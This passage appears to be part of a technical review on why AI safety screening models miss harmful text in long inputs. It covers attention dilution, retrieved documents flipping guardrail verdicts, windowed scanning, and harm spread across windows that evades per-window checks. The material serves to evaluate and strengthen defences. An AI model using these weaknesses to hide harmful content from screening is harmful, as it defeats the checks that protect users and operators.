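A test cell is one combination of conditions, such as harmful passages in the middle of 8,192-word inputs. If a cell has too few samples, random variation can look like an effect of length. For a measured recall *p* and *n* independent samples, the usual approximate margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). This gives a 95% confidence interval, meaning that about 95 out of 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true value. With 200 samples and a recall of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be between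 74.5% and 85.5%.

| Samples in the cell | Margin at 80% recall | Margin at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | ±13.9 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples. For most audits, 200 samples per cell is a reasonable starting point, because the drops in detection that matter are usually much larger than 5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating in advance how large a difference a test can reliably detect.

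The simple formula is unreliable in small cells and when recall is close to 0% or 100%. If a model catches none of 50 harmful passages, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, a better method for such cases, gives an upper limit of about 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred samples. Liu and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their cells of 100, where the widest margin is about 9.6 points. They do not draw conclusions from small differences between results whose intervals largely overlap.

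Cells of harmless inputs often need to be larger. If a model flags 4 of 200 harmless inputs, the measured false positive rate is 2%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. For a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day, that range corresponds to about 80 to 500 false alarms a day.

The samples also have to be independent, which rules out counting inputs that contain the same passage as separate samples. If a tester puts 40 harmful passages at five positions each, the test has 200 inputs but only 40 passages. In the worst case, when the model labels a passage the same way at every position, the margin of error at 80% recall is 12.4 points instead of 5.5. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles this by resampling whole groups of related inputs to estimate the error. Cloudflare's study has the same limitation, because its 18,400 calls covered only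 33 scripts over 3 MB. But even if those 33 scripts are treated as the entire sample, the upper limit for the detection rate is about 34%, far below the rate for small files.

Using the same passages at both lengths makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model catches 160 of 200 passages in short inputs and 140 of 200 in long ones. If the two tests used different passages, the 10-point fall would have a margin of error of about 8.4 points. If they used the same 200, and the model caught 24 only in the short inputs and 4 only in the long ones, the fall would still be 10 points but the margin would be about 5, because differences between passages would no longer add to the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues sampled passages separately for each length, which works with thousands of inputs but would make a smaller test much less precise.

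A practical first test could place each of 200 harmful and 200 harmless passages in inputs of four lengths (256, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 words), at the beginning, middle and end. That makes 4,800 inputs and about 78 million tokens, three-quarters of them in the longest inputs. An operator whose logs contain few requests above 8,192 words could leave out the longest length at first and use those tokens for more samples at the lengths users send. If recall falls sharply between two lengths, the operator can add a length between them and test it with new passages, so that a chance result in the first round doesn't carry over into the second.

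## Why a harmful passage counts for less in a long input

A length test can show that a screening model misses more harm in long inputs, but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. If harmless text dilutes a harmful passage by taking weight away from it, removing that text should restore detection. If any harmless document makes the model more lenient, the model could mislabel even a short piece of the input. Most of the evidence points to dilution, though one study of retrieved documents doesn't fully fit that explanation.

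### How attention divides a fixed total

Dilution starts with attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. For attention, it computes three more lists per token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a document's title, and the value like the document's text. The model multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score, which is high when the two match well.

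A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares. For *n* tokens with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the calculation is:

share of token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The step outputs an average of all the values, weighted by these shares. The shares add up to 100%, and softmax never gives a token exactly zero, so every extra token slightly reduces the others' shares. In a screening model, the shares given out by the last token of the input matter most, because the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" straight after it.

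Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens sits among 200 harmless ones, and each harmful token scores 2 points higher than each harmless one. Each harmful token then has e², or about 7.39, times as much weight as a harmless one. The passage's total weight is 50 × 7.39, or about 369, so it gets 369 / (369 + 200), or 65%, of the attention. Among 30,000 harmless tokens, it gets 369 / (369 + 30,000), or 1.2%, although its scores haven't changed.

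| Lead of the passage's score | Share among 200 harmless tokens | Among 1,000 | Among 5,000 | Among 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 65% | 27% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| 4 points | 93% | 73% | 35% | 8.3% |
| 6 points | 99% | 95% | 80% | 40% |

A bigger lead only delays the passage's loss of attention. To keep 65% of the attention among 30,000 harmless tokens, the passage would need a lead of about 7 points.

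Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if attention scores stay within a fixed range, no token's share of attention can exceed e^δ / *n*, where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores and *n* is the number of tokens. This limit falls as the input gets longer. They also showed that a transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps its scores within such a range because its vocabulary is finite.

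The width of that range varies greatly within a single model. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of 5.7 per head, with extremes of 2.3 and 14.8, when Google's Gemma 2B processed about 4,000 tokens of computer code. In a head with the average range, no token could hold more than 1% of the attention once the input passed about 30,000 tokens. In the head with the widest range, that limit would not apply until the input passed 260 million tokens. Some heads can therefore still concentrate their attention on a few tokens at any input length a service is likely to receive.

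The limit comes from softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a different function, entmax, can keep attention on a few tokens as the input grows.

In real screening models, the harmful passage's share of attention falls less steeply than in the toy case with a 2-point lead, where it falls by a factor of 53. Chen and colleagues measured the last token's attention in six models, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, an increase similar to the toy case's, the passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. One likely reason is that the passage has a larger lead in some heads. Part of the models' attention also goes to the chat template, which doesn't grow with the input. In most of the six, the template's share fell only slightly, while the filler's share rose steadily.

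### Separating dilution from length

As an input grows, the harmful passage becomes a smaller part of it, and the model has more tokens to process. Chen and colleagues separated these two causes with a control test of 8,800 inputs. They repeated a harmful sample until it filled the input, instead of surrounding it with Wikipedia text.

| Input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Fall |
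|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Harmful sample repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

The repeated inputs are just as long but contain no harmless text to compete for attention. Their fall of 17.9 points is therefore an estimate of the damage from length alone, and the remaining 33 points or so are attributed to dilution. The two versions differ by 9.4 points even at 256 words, because harmless text already surrounds the sample at that length. The first row differs slightly from the averages given earlier for 15 configurations, but it matches the average for 13 models if only the strict reading is counted for the two models that have two readings.

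However, the control changes more than dilution. A 100-word sample appears more than 300 times in the longest input, including at the beginning and end, where detection tends to be best. These extra copies could offset some of the effect of length, so 17.9 points may be an underestimate. But the longest inputs also exceed some models' context windows, which would raise the figure.

Chen and colleagues also repeated only harmful samples. A model that labelled any repetitive text "unsafe" would do well on this test without recognising the harm. An operator who runs the same control should also repeat harmless samples and check how many the model flags.

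In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. The inputs in the main tests were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 50% at a fixed input length, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences. They found fewer harmful sentences when the researchers added harmless ones and kept the number of harmful ones fixed.

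Both results support dilution, but the task was harder than screening. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the models often flagged about the right number of sentences, but the wrong ones. A screening model only has to detect that an input contains harm, so its performance might drop less than these results suggest.

Length itself also reduces accuracy, even when a model can find the relevant text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information needed and the final question in exam, maths and coding problems. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite all the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam problems, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

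The researchers found a similar loss when they hid all the irrelevant tokens from the model's attention. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. That distance could account for part of the 17.9-point fall in the repeated-sample test. Hiding filler inside a model may therefore not restore its short-input performance, whereas cutting the filler out of the input also removes the distance.

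### From attention to the verdict

If dilution causes the missed detections, its effects should be visible between the attention step and the final label. Chen and colleagues looked for these effects in the same six models. A language model gives every candidate word a score before it writes one. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a "safe" answer from the highest score for an "unsafe" one. If this margin is positive, the model will answer "unsafe".

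On harmful inputs, the average margin shrank in all six models as length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, and in several the scores came to favour "safe". In the control with repeated samples, attention to the harmful text rose with length, and most models' margins stayed stable or grew slightly. Chen and colleagues say recall did not drop in this control, but they also report a 17.9-point fall. Much of that fall may have come from the other seven models, or from answers that the software could not read.

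*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of document search, shows how a smaller share of attention can change what the later layers receive. The researchers gave a small model up to 10,000 documents at once and asked it to name the one that answered a question. With 500 documents, the right one accounted for 91% of the output of a key attention layer. With 10,000, it accounted for 1%, although the total output shrank by only 36%. The later layers still received a fairly strong signal, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents. The model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

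If the same thing happens in a screening model, the layers that produce the label receive mostly information about harmless text, for which "safe" would be a reasonable label.

To test whether the three measurements move together, Chen and colleagues compared 48 sets of averages, one for each of the six models at each of eight lengths. All three fall as inputs grow, so they would be correlated even if none affected the others. They therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part that length can explain. A value of +1 would mean that two measurements rise and fall together perfectly.

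| Pair of measurements | Correlation | After removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the harmful passage and margin | +0.76 | +0.65 |
| Margin and unsafe recall | +0.88 | +0.83 |
| Attention to the harmful passage and unsafe recall | +0.73 | +0.56 |

The strongest of these is the least informative, because the margin largely determines the label. The other two may partly reflect differences between models. For example, PolyGuard had the highest recall of the six on the longest inputs, and its most selective heads also gave the harmful passage the most attention. Better training could have produced both. Each model supplies eight of the 48 sets, so the sets are not independent and the paper's small *p*-values overstate the certainty. The researchers call the result "mediation consistency" and do not claim that it proves cause.

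Averages over all attention heads hide how much the heads differ in their attention to the harmful passage. In each of the six models, the top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention to that passage. Chen and colleagues also found heads that consistently gave more attention per token to the harmful passage than to the filler, whatever the input's length. Most of these were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers.

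The researchers compared each screening model with the general language model it was trained from. The ranking of attention heads by attention to the harmful passage was similar before and after safety training, with a correlation of at least 0.74. On the longest inputs, however, the top-ranked heads in the screening models gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as those in the original models.

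Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training strengthens an existing ability to pick out relevant text instead of creating a new one. This conclusion fits the ranking of heads as a whole better than the very top of it, where the two versions' lists overlapped by 9% to 47%.

In the document-search study, individual heads could also pick out the right text in longer inputs than the model as a whole could. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the key layer ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, the figure for individual heads fell to 8%.

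Changing something inside a model gives stronger evidence of cause than finding a correlation. In the masking test described earlier, hiding the filler raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse. They hid the passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible, and the models still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time.

This comparison rules out the explanation that any shorter view of the input would have helped. But if the masking worked completely, the 24.0% are false alarms, and some of the correct labels on full inputs may be lucky for the same reason. Masking also removes the filler's meaning as well as its share of the model's attention, so it can't distinguish dilution from the possibility that encyclopaedia text makes a request seem innocent.

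The amplification test comes closer to isolating the effect of attention. The researchers left the whole input visible and multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8 in only the selected 5% of heads. They then rescaled the attention weights to add up to 100%. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

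The selected heads therefore influence the verdict, but even an eightfold boost recovered less than a third of what masking did. The other 95% of heads, or earlier steps that the test didn't change, may account for some of the difference. The test explains the failure but can't serve as a defence, because it requires knowing where the harmful passage is. A usable defence would have to sharpen the heads' attention without that knowledge.

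The causal evidence is stronger in document search. Gollapudi and colleagues let the model's later layers attend to only 256 shortlisted documents out of 10,000. On one set of questions, this raised the success rate from 0.5% to 78.5%, close to the 79.5% of a conventional search model. In another version, they kept all the documents in view but changed the softmax step so that differences in score counted for more as the number of documents grew. This raised the success rate on the same questions to 56.8%. Attention dilution clearly caused much of that failure, but the researchers tested these changes on small models trained to find documents, which is a different task from judging harm.

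### When one document does most of the damage

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that dilution alone would not predict. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a service looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the request. The researchers screened each of 6,795 harmful questions twice, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for it. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they instructed to act as screening models.

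The main measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs that get a different label when the documents are added. On average, 10.9% of the judgements on questions flipped, and 72% of those flips turned a correct label into a wrong one. The share of harmful questions that the models missed rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 flipped on 24% of the questions, and the most stable model on only 3%. When the models screened AI-written answers, 8.4% of the judgements flipped.

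The researchers then varied the number of documents from one to ten. A single document caused many of the flips, and further documents added few. They conclude that input length is probably not the main cause. If dilution alone were responsible, the damage should keep growing as documents are added. In the toy case with a 2-point lead, one harmless document of 1,000 tokens would leave the passage with 27% of the attention, and ten would leave it with less than 4%.

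Another possible cause, suggested by She and colleagues, is that screening models associate informative text with safe content, so a Wikipedia passage pushes the label towards "safe" whatever the question. They repeated the test on 1,569 harmless questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones. About 14% of the judgements flipped, but only a third of those flips were from right to wrong, and false positives fell overall. Dilution could produce the same drift, however, because a suspicious-looking question would also lose weight. Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced flips on harmful questions in only three of the five models, and in four of the five a larger share of the remaining flips were from right to wrong.

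### Why the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found that recall kept falling over a long range of lengths, while She and colleagues found that the first document caused most of the disturbance. The contrast is clearest for Llama Guard 3, which both teams tested. In the first study, its recall fell by about 40 points between 256 and 4,096 words. In the second, five documents flipped fewer than a quarter of its judgements, and it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards.

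Length explains less of this than it might seem to. Each document had at least 1,000 characters, but most inputs with eight documents were too long for Llama Guard 2, which comes from a model with a window of about 8,000 tokens, or more than 5,000 words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, more than half of the drop in average recall had happened by 4,096 words. However, the document study stops well short of 32,768 words, so it can't show what happens at the longest lengths.

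The flip rate counts improvements and mistakes alike, so it can stay level while detection gets worse. With one document, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful questions were for the worse. With ten documents, 94.7% were. The net number of extra missed questions per 100 flips therefore rose from about 10 to 89. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from about 1 to 50. Extra documents made these two models considerably worse at detecting harmful questions, although this barely shows in the flip rate. The other three models showed no such clear trend.

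She and her colleagues compare each question with and without documents, so their result includes the effect of adding any harmless text. The shortest inputs in Chen and colleagues' main test already contain filler, so their length curve leaves out most of this initial effect. The 9.4-point gap between repeated and surrounded samples at 256 words may reflect it.

In the document study, the harmful question always came after the documents, where it was easy to find because screening models detect harmful text better at the ends of user prompts. It also had the word "Question" in front of it, a label that Chen and colleagues' harmful samples lacked. The document study therefore shows how a screening model handles a user's harmful question in a typical retrieval service, but it provides little evidence about how a model handles a harmful paragraph inside one of the documents.

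The studies also seem to disagree on whether related filler helps or hurts detection. Chen et al. found that it slightly raised recall, and suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to risk. When She et al. compared retrieved passages with random ones, the random passages flipped fewer verdicts on harmful questions in Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4 and slightly more in Llama Guard 2.

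The two studies disagree less when their results are compared model by model. The one exception to Chen and colleagues' finding was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, a screening model derived from GPT-oss-20B. In both studies, therefore, related text did more harm than unrelated text for this family and less for Llama Guard 4. The studies clearly conflict only on Llama Guard 3.

The choice of filler may explain that remaining conflict. Chen and colleagues screened their filler for harmful text beforehand, while She and colleagues describe no such step. A keyword search for a harmful question could return an article about weapons or poisons, which might push a model towards an "unsafe" verdict and cause more flips. A calm, factual article on the same subject could also make the question look like research. Switching to a search method based on meaning reduced the flips on harmful questions in all five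 models, so the choice of documents clearly has some effect.

An operator can test which pattern applies to their service by screening the same harmful requests alone, with one ordinary document and with ten, and counting separately the verdicts that change in each direction. If most of the loss in detection comes with the first document, shorter inputs may not help much unless the harmful text is separated from the harmless text around it. If the loss keeps growing as documents are added, the case for screening less text at a time is stronger.

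## Scanning a long input in pieces

An operator can cut a long input into windows, run the screening model on each one and combine the results into a single verdict. This covers the whole input, and a short harmful passage makes up a larger share of its window than of the full input, so harmless text dilutes it less. The main drawback is more false alarms, because every extra window gives the model another chance to flag something harmless.

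### Choosing the window size and overlap

The harmful passage at tokens 1,000 to 1,050 makes up about 0.26% of the 20,000-token request described earlier, but it would make up 10% of a 512-token window. In the toy case with a 2-point lead, its share of the attention would rise from 1.9% to 45%.

Forty non-overlapping windows would split the passage across a boundary, as shown earlier, and the model might recognise one half or neither. If a new window starts every 256 tokens instead, the fourth window runs from token 769 to token 1,280 and contains the whole passage. The model then has to read 78 windows, or nearly 40,000 tokens, about twice as many as before.

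The overlap determines the longest passage that is certain to fit inside one window, wherever the passage starts. If windows hold *W* tokens and start every *S* tokens, at least one will contain all of any passage of up to *W* − *S* + 1 tokens. For 512-token windows that start every 256 tokens, the limit is 257 tokens, or roughly 170 words. A 50-token overlap would be enough for the 51-token passage and would take only 44 windows, but an operator can't know in advance how long a harmful passage will be. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open screening model from the company Astroware AI, suggests starting each window half a window after the previous one. Operators can change this interval without retraining the model.

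With the 112-token chat template from the earlier example, half-window overlap requires 99 windows, and the model processes about 50,000 tokens in total because every window includes the template.

A window can also be longer than the inputs the model was trained on, even if it fits in the context window. HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, although one example in its report uses windows of 4,096. Its successor, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), was trained on inputs of up to 2,048. An operator who chooses windows longer than the training inputs should test detection at that length first.

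Windows can vary in size. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a study of instruction files for AI agents, splits each file at its headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks, on the reasoning that genuine instructions tend to follow the same structure. Splitting this way keeps sentences whole, but whoever writes the file controls its structure, so an operator still needs to set a maximum size for each piece.

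Processing twice as many tokens may take less than twice as long. In a standard language model, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The 78 windows need about a twentieth as many comparisons as one pass over the full 20,000 tokens, though the rest of the computation roughly doubles. An operator with enough hardware can also process the windows in parallel.

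### Combining the verdicts

The most common rule treats the whole request as unsafe if any window is unsafe. If the screening model produces scores, this means comparing the highest window score with the threshold. The rule makes sense because the main model may act on a single harmful paragraph, however many harmless ones surround it.

Averaging the scores would bring dilution back. If the window with the harmful passage scores 0.95 and the other 77 score 0.02 each, the average is 0.03, far below any practical threshold.

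Flagging an input only when two windows are judged unsafe greatly reduces false alarms, but it could miss the passage in the example, because only the fourth window contains all of it. This rule works better for harm that recurs, such as abuse throughout a long chat transcript.

Another option is to send a flagged window and its neighbours to a more capable model, as in a cascade. In the example, that model would read 1,024 tokens instead of 20,000. It could correct a false alarm, but it would not receive a passage that the first model had missed. The study of instruction files instead ranks the pieces and sends a fixed number of the most suspicious to a second model, so a piece does not have to be flagged first. Sending only a few takes less computation but may leave out the harmful piece, while sending many again surrounds it with harmless text.

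Because windows show roughly where the suspicious text is, a service could also remove that text instead of refusing the request. Liu and colleagues tested a related method, PromptLocate, which finds a planted instruction and deletes it before the main model reads the document. On their synthetic documents, it reduced the attacks' success rates from 94–100% to 32–56%. Removal could avoid refusing an honest user whose document contains someone else's instruction, but at these success rates it is too unreliable to be the only defence.

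### How false alarms add up

Let *f* be the chance that the model flags a harmless window. The chance that it passes the window is 1 − *f*. If the windows are independent, it passes all *N* of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| False positive rate per window | Rate per request with 40 windows | With 78 windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
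| 0.1% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 33% | 54% |
| 5% | 87% | 98% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window would be excellent for short prompts, but with 78 windows it blocks about one harmless request in 13. To keep the rate for the whole request at 1%, the operator would need a per-window rate of *f* = 1 − 0.99^(1/78), or about 0.013%. Confirming a rate that low is difficult because, by the Wilson interval, the model would have to pass about 30,000 independent harmless windows without a false alarm.

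Overlapping windows aren't independent, however. Except near the two ends of the request, every token in the example appears in two windows, so a harmless sentence that causes one window to be flagged will often cause the next to be flagged too. If the windows always gave matching results in pairs, the 78 windows would be equivalent to 39 independent ones, and the false-positive rate per request would be 3.8% instead of 7.5%. Even windows that don't overlap usually share an author, subject and format, so their results can also be correlated.

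If the false-alarm rate averages 0.1% per window, the rate for the whole request must lie between 0.1% and 7.8%. It is 0.1% if the same requests trigger every window, and 7.8% if no request triggers more than one. The formula's answer is therefore close to the worst case. But dependence between windows concentrates false alarms in certain documents. A computer security manual might trigger a dozen windows every time someone submits it, while sales contracts pass. An operator should therefore report the false-alarm rate for each common type of document as well as overall.

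The rate per window also has to be measured on the operator's own text, since a detector can do well on benchmark prompts but fail on fragments of ordinary files. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates prompt injection detectors, excluded two public models because they flagged every harmless piece of README files, the introductory documents in software projects. One of the two also flagged simple sentences such as "The weather is nice today," so cutting the input into windows can't fix its false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same detector on long documents, and it flagged every harmless one in all four synthetic collections.

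### Setting the threshold for the whole request

A threshold chosen for single prompts will usually be too low for the highest of 78 scores. For example, the smaller of the two HaloGuard 1.0 models has an average false positive rate of 4.3% on the benchmark prompts in *HaloGuard 1.0*. According to that report, a 10,000-token input takes about four windows of 4,096 tokens. If the same rate applied to each window independently, the model would flag 16% of harmless inputs of that length.

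A more reliable method is to set the threshold using complete requests. The operator collects, say, 1,000 harmless requests, scores every window and keeps the highest score for each request. Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of those 1,000 scores blocks ten requests, or 1%. This accounts for the dependence between windows without a formula. The operator should then check the threshold on new requests, because ten false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate of 0.5% to 1.8%.

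Requests of different lengths may need different thresholds. A single threshold produces more false alarms on long documents, because they have more windows. Separate thresholds can keep the false-alarm rate the same across lengths, but they make the model least sensitive on the longest inputs, where an attacker has the most room to hide harmful text. An operator should repeat the detection test at each length and position with the new thresholds before accepting that trade-off.

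If a screening model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", an operator who runs it on their own computers can usually set a threshold on the difference between its scores for the two words.

### What windows recovered in tests

Chen and colleagues tested this approach, which they call chunked detection, on six screening models. They used non-overlapping windows of 64 to 512 words and classified the whole input as unsafe if any window was classified as unsafe. They did not raise the threshold to account for the number of windows.

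Their main measure is F1, the score introduced earlier, here with a maximum of 100. With recall *R* and precision *P* (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful), the formula is:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On inputs of 32,768 words, windows of 256 words raised the average F1 score from 40.2 to 78.1.

| Text screened at once | Number of windows | F1 score | False positive rate | Approximate recall |
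|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 40.2 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9% | 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4% | 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7% | 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5% | 95% |

The false positive rate and recall for the whole input are averages across the six models. The other recall figures are estimates based on the F1 scores, the false positive rates and the test's mix of 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs. The same method gives 28% recall for the whole input, close to the measured 29%.

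All four window sizes have nearly the same F1 score, but they differ greatly in how many harmless requests they block. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests of this length, ten of them harmful. Screening each input whole would catch about three of the ten and block about 160 harmless requests. Using 512-word windows would catch eight and block about 350, while using 64-word windows would catch nine or ten but block about 750. The larger windows are the better choice here if harmless users matter at all.

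This difference doesn't show up in F1 because more than half of the test inputs are harmful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable, so it also compares detectors at thresholds that keep the false positive rate low. An operator should compare window sizes the same way, by fixing an acceptable rate of false alarms per request and measuring recall at that rate.

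The false positive rate rose more slowly with input length than the formula predicts from the rate on the shortest inputs. With a single 256-word window, the rate was 14.2%. If 128 independent windows each had that rate, the models would flag almost every harmless input, but they flagged 45.4%. Most of those windows contained only pre-filtered Wikipedia text, so their individual rates were much lower than 14.2%. Rates on ordinary documents could be higher.

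Chen and colleagues placed many of the harmful samples where window boundaries split them, which probably made detection harder. In the earlier example, the 100-word sample a quarter of the way through an 8,192-word input occupies words 2,024 to 2,123. A 256-word window ends at word 2,048, so the sample's first 25 words fall in one window and the other 75 in the next. The same thing happens at all three inner positions in any prompt at least four times as long as the window, because the input lengths and window sizes are all powers of two. The models therefore recovered much of their recall even though the windows split every sample in the inner positions. Overlapping windows might have improved the results further, but the study did not test them.

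Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in a separate test on long documents with planted instructions. They also split each document into equal segments and treated the whole document as an attack if the detector flagged any segment, but this did not resolve the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

### Adapting the windows to the input's length

Chen and colleagues also tested a version that changes the window size to suit the input. For each screening model, they divided part of their test data into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight lengths and two types of text (user prompts and AI-written answers). For each group, they recorded which of the four window sizes gave the highest F1 score, or whether the model did best without windows. These records form a lookup table that stays fixed once the system is in use.

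The system first screens a new input whole. If the model labels it unsafe, the process stops. Otherwise, the system looks up the input's length and type in the table. If the table lists a recommended window size, the system scans the input in windows of that size.

On held-out inputs, this adaptive version raised the average F1 score across all eight lengths from 64.9 to 82.0. The false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The models read 1.4 times as many tokens as in a single pass on the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many on the longest. The first pass over the whole input accounts for part of that increase, and repeated chat templates probably account for much of the rest.

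Most of the improvement didn't depend on adapting to length. The researchers averaged results over five tests, using F1 for three and recall for the two that contained only harmful inputs.

| Method | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| Whole input only | 61.8 |
| One fixed window setting | 82.2 |
| Setting chosen by length | 82.6 |
| Setting chosen by length and type of text | 83.4 |
| Full adaptive version, with the whole-input check first | 83.6 |

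The fixed setting accounted for 20.4 of the 21.8 points gained. The averages overstate how well all the window methods perform, since two of the tests had no harmless inputs to flag by mistake. But on the main test, which included harmless inputs, the fixed setting still accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain in F1. For most operators, one window size is a sensible starting point, because it is easier to audit than a table of sizes for each model and type of text. A simple exception for short inputs is still worthwhile, because at 256 words, screening the whole input gave a slightly higher F1 score than any window size.

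The choice of screening model matters more. Over the five tests, the adaptive version raised NemotronGuardV3's average by 40.0 points and LlamaGuard3's by 26.4, but Qwen3Guard's by only 1.8. PolyGuard's average fell by 0.1. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard already did well on most of these tests, so scanning in windows added processing for almost no benefit.

YuFeng-XGuard improved for a different reason. Most of its answers on the set of 320 long attack prompts had been unreadable, but it could evidently recognise the harm once the text was short enough for it to answer properly. Its recall on that set rose from 10.6% to 100%. These prompts are also an easy case for windows, because harmful examples run throughout them and many windows therefore contain something to detect.

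The gains extended beyond English Wikipedia filler. The adaptive version raised the average F1 score from 47.0 to 71.0 in real chat conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 in computer code and from 57.4 to 74.1 in Chinese text. Its effect on false positives was less consistent. When two sets of AI-written answers were lengthened with Wikipedia text, the false positive rate rose from 26.3% to 31.5% in one set and fell from 24.9% to 23.7% in the other. An operator can't assume that an increase in false positives on one type of document will also occur on another.

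### Harm that no single window shows

*Prompt Overflow* found that harmful meaning spread across windows can escape window-by-window checks, even when the windows overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* claims that its overlapping scan catches such inputs, but its description of the scan gives no test results to support this.

The defence is a second check that covers the whole input, for example by running a screening model with a large enough context window over the full text. The adaptive system described above already does this in its first pass, which added only 0.1 to 0.3 points to the five-test average. But that result is weak evidence about harm spread across windows, because the main test puts a complete harmful sample in one place. The first pass also uses the same screening model that scans the windows, so it remains vulnerable to dilution.

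*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes another version, which combines evidence from the windows. A language model divides the input into overlapping windows and sends each to another model, which returns a verdict, a confidence level and any suspicious features it found. The first model then looks for features in different windows that could belong to the same attack. This preserves more information than a list of "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but the final decision can't take into account anything the reports leave out. *HaloGuard 1.0* raises a similar objection to summarising long inputs before screening them.

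Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, tested the system on 400 attack prompts and 200 harmless ones. With GPT-5.2 as the screening model, the system detected 98% of the attacks, compared with 59.6% when GPT-5.2 screened each prompt in a single pass. The false positive rate was 2% for the full system and 1.67% for the single pass. Processing took up to three times as long.

However, the single-pass figures are inconsistent. The paper reports a precision of 100%, which would mean no false alarms, but also the false positive rate of 1.67%. Neither that rate nor the recall of 59.6% corresponds to a whole number of prompts in sets of 200 and 400. The single-pass test may have used different prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

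The full system's results are consistent with one another, but they don't show that combining evidence caused the improvement. The system also decodes disguised text and screens shorter pieces, and Shavit did not test these steps separately. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and 200 is too few to measure a 2% false positive rate precisely. Shavit also acknowledges not testing attackers who fully adapt to the detector.

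A convincing test would take harmful inputs that the window-by-window check misses, preferably written by people who did not build the defence, and measure how many the second check catches. It would also need harmless documents that mention the same subjects in several places, such as safety manuals and long news reports. Otherwise, a model that flagged inputs for their subject alone would appear to be combining information from different pieces.

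The comparison should also keep the total false positive rate the same with and without the second check. If an operator allows 1% for the whole system and gives half of that to each check, the rate per window in the 78-window example must fall from 0.013% to about 0.006%. This stricter threshold could make the window check miss some harmful passages it used to catch, so adding the second check is worthwhile only if it catches more than the window check newly misses.

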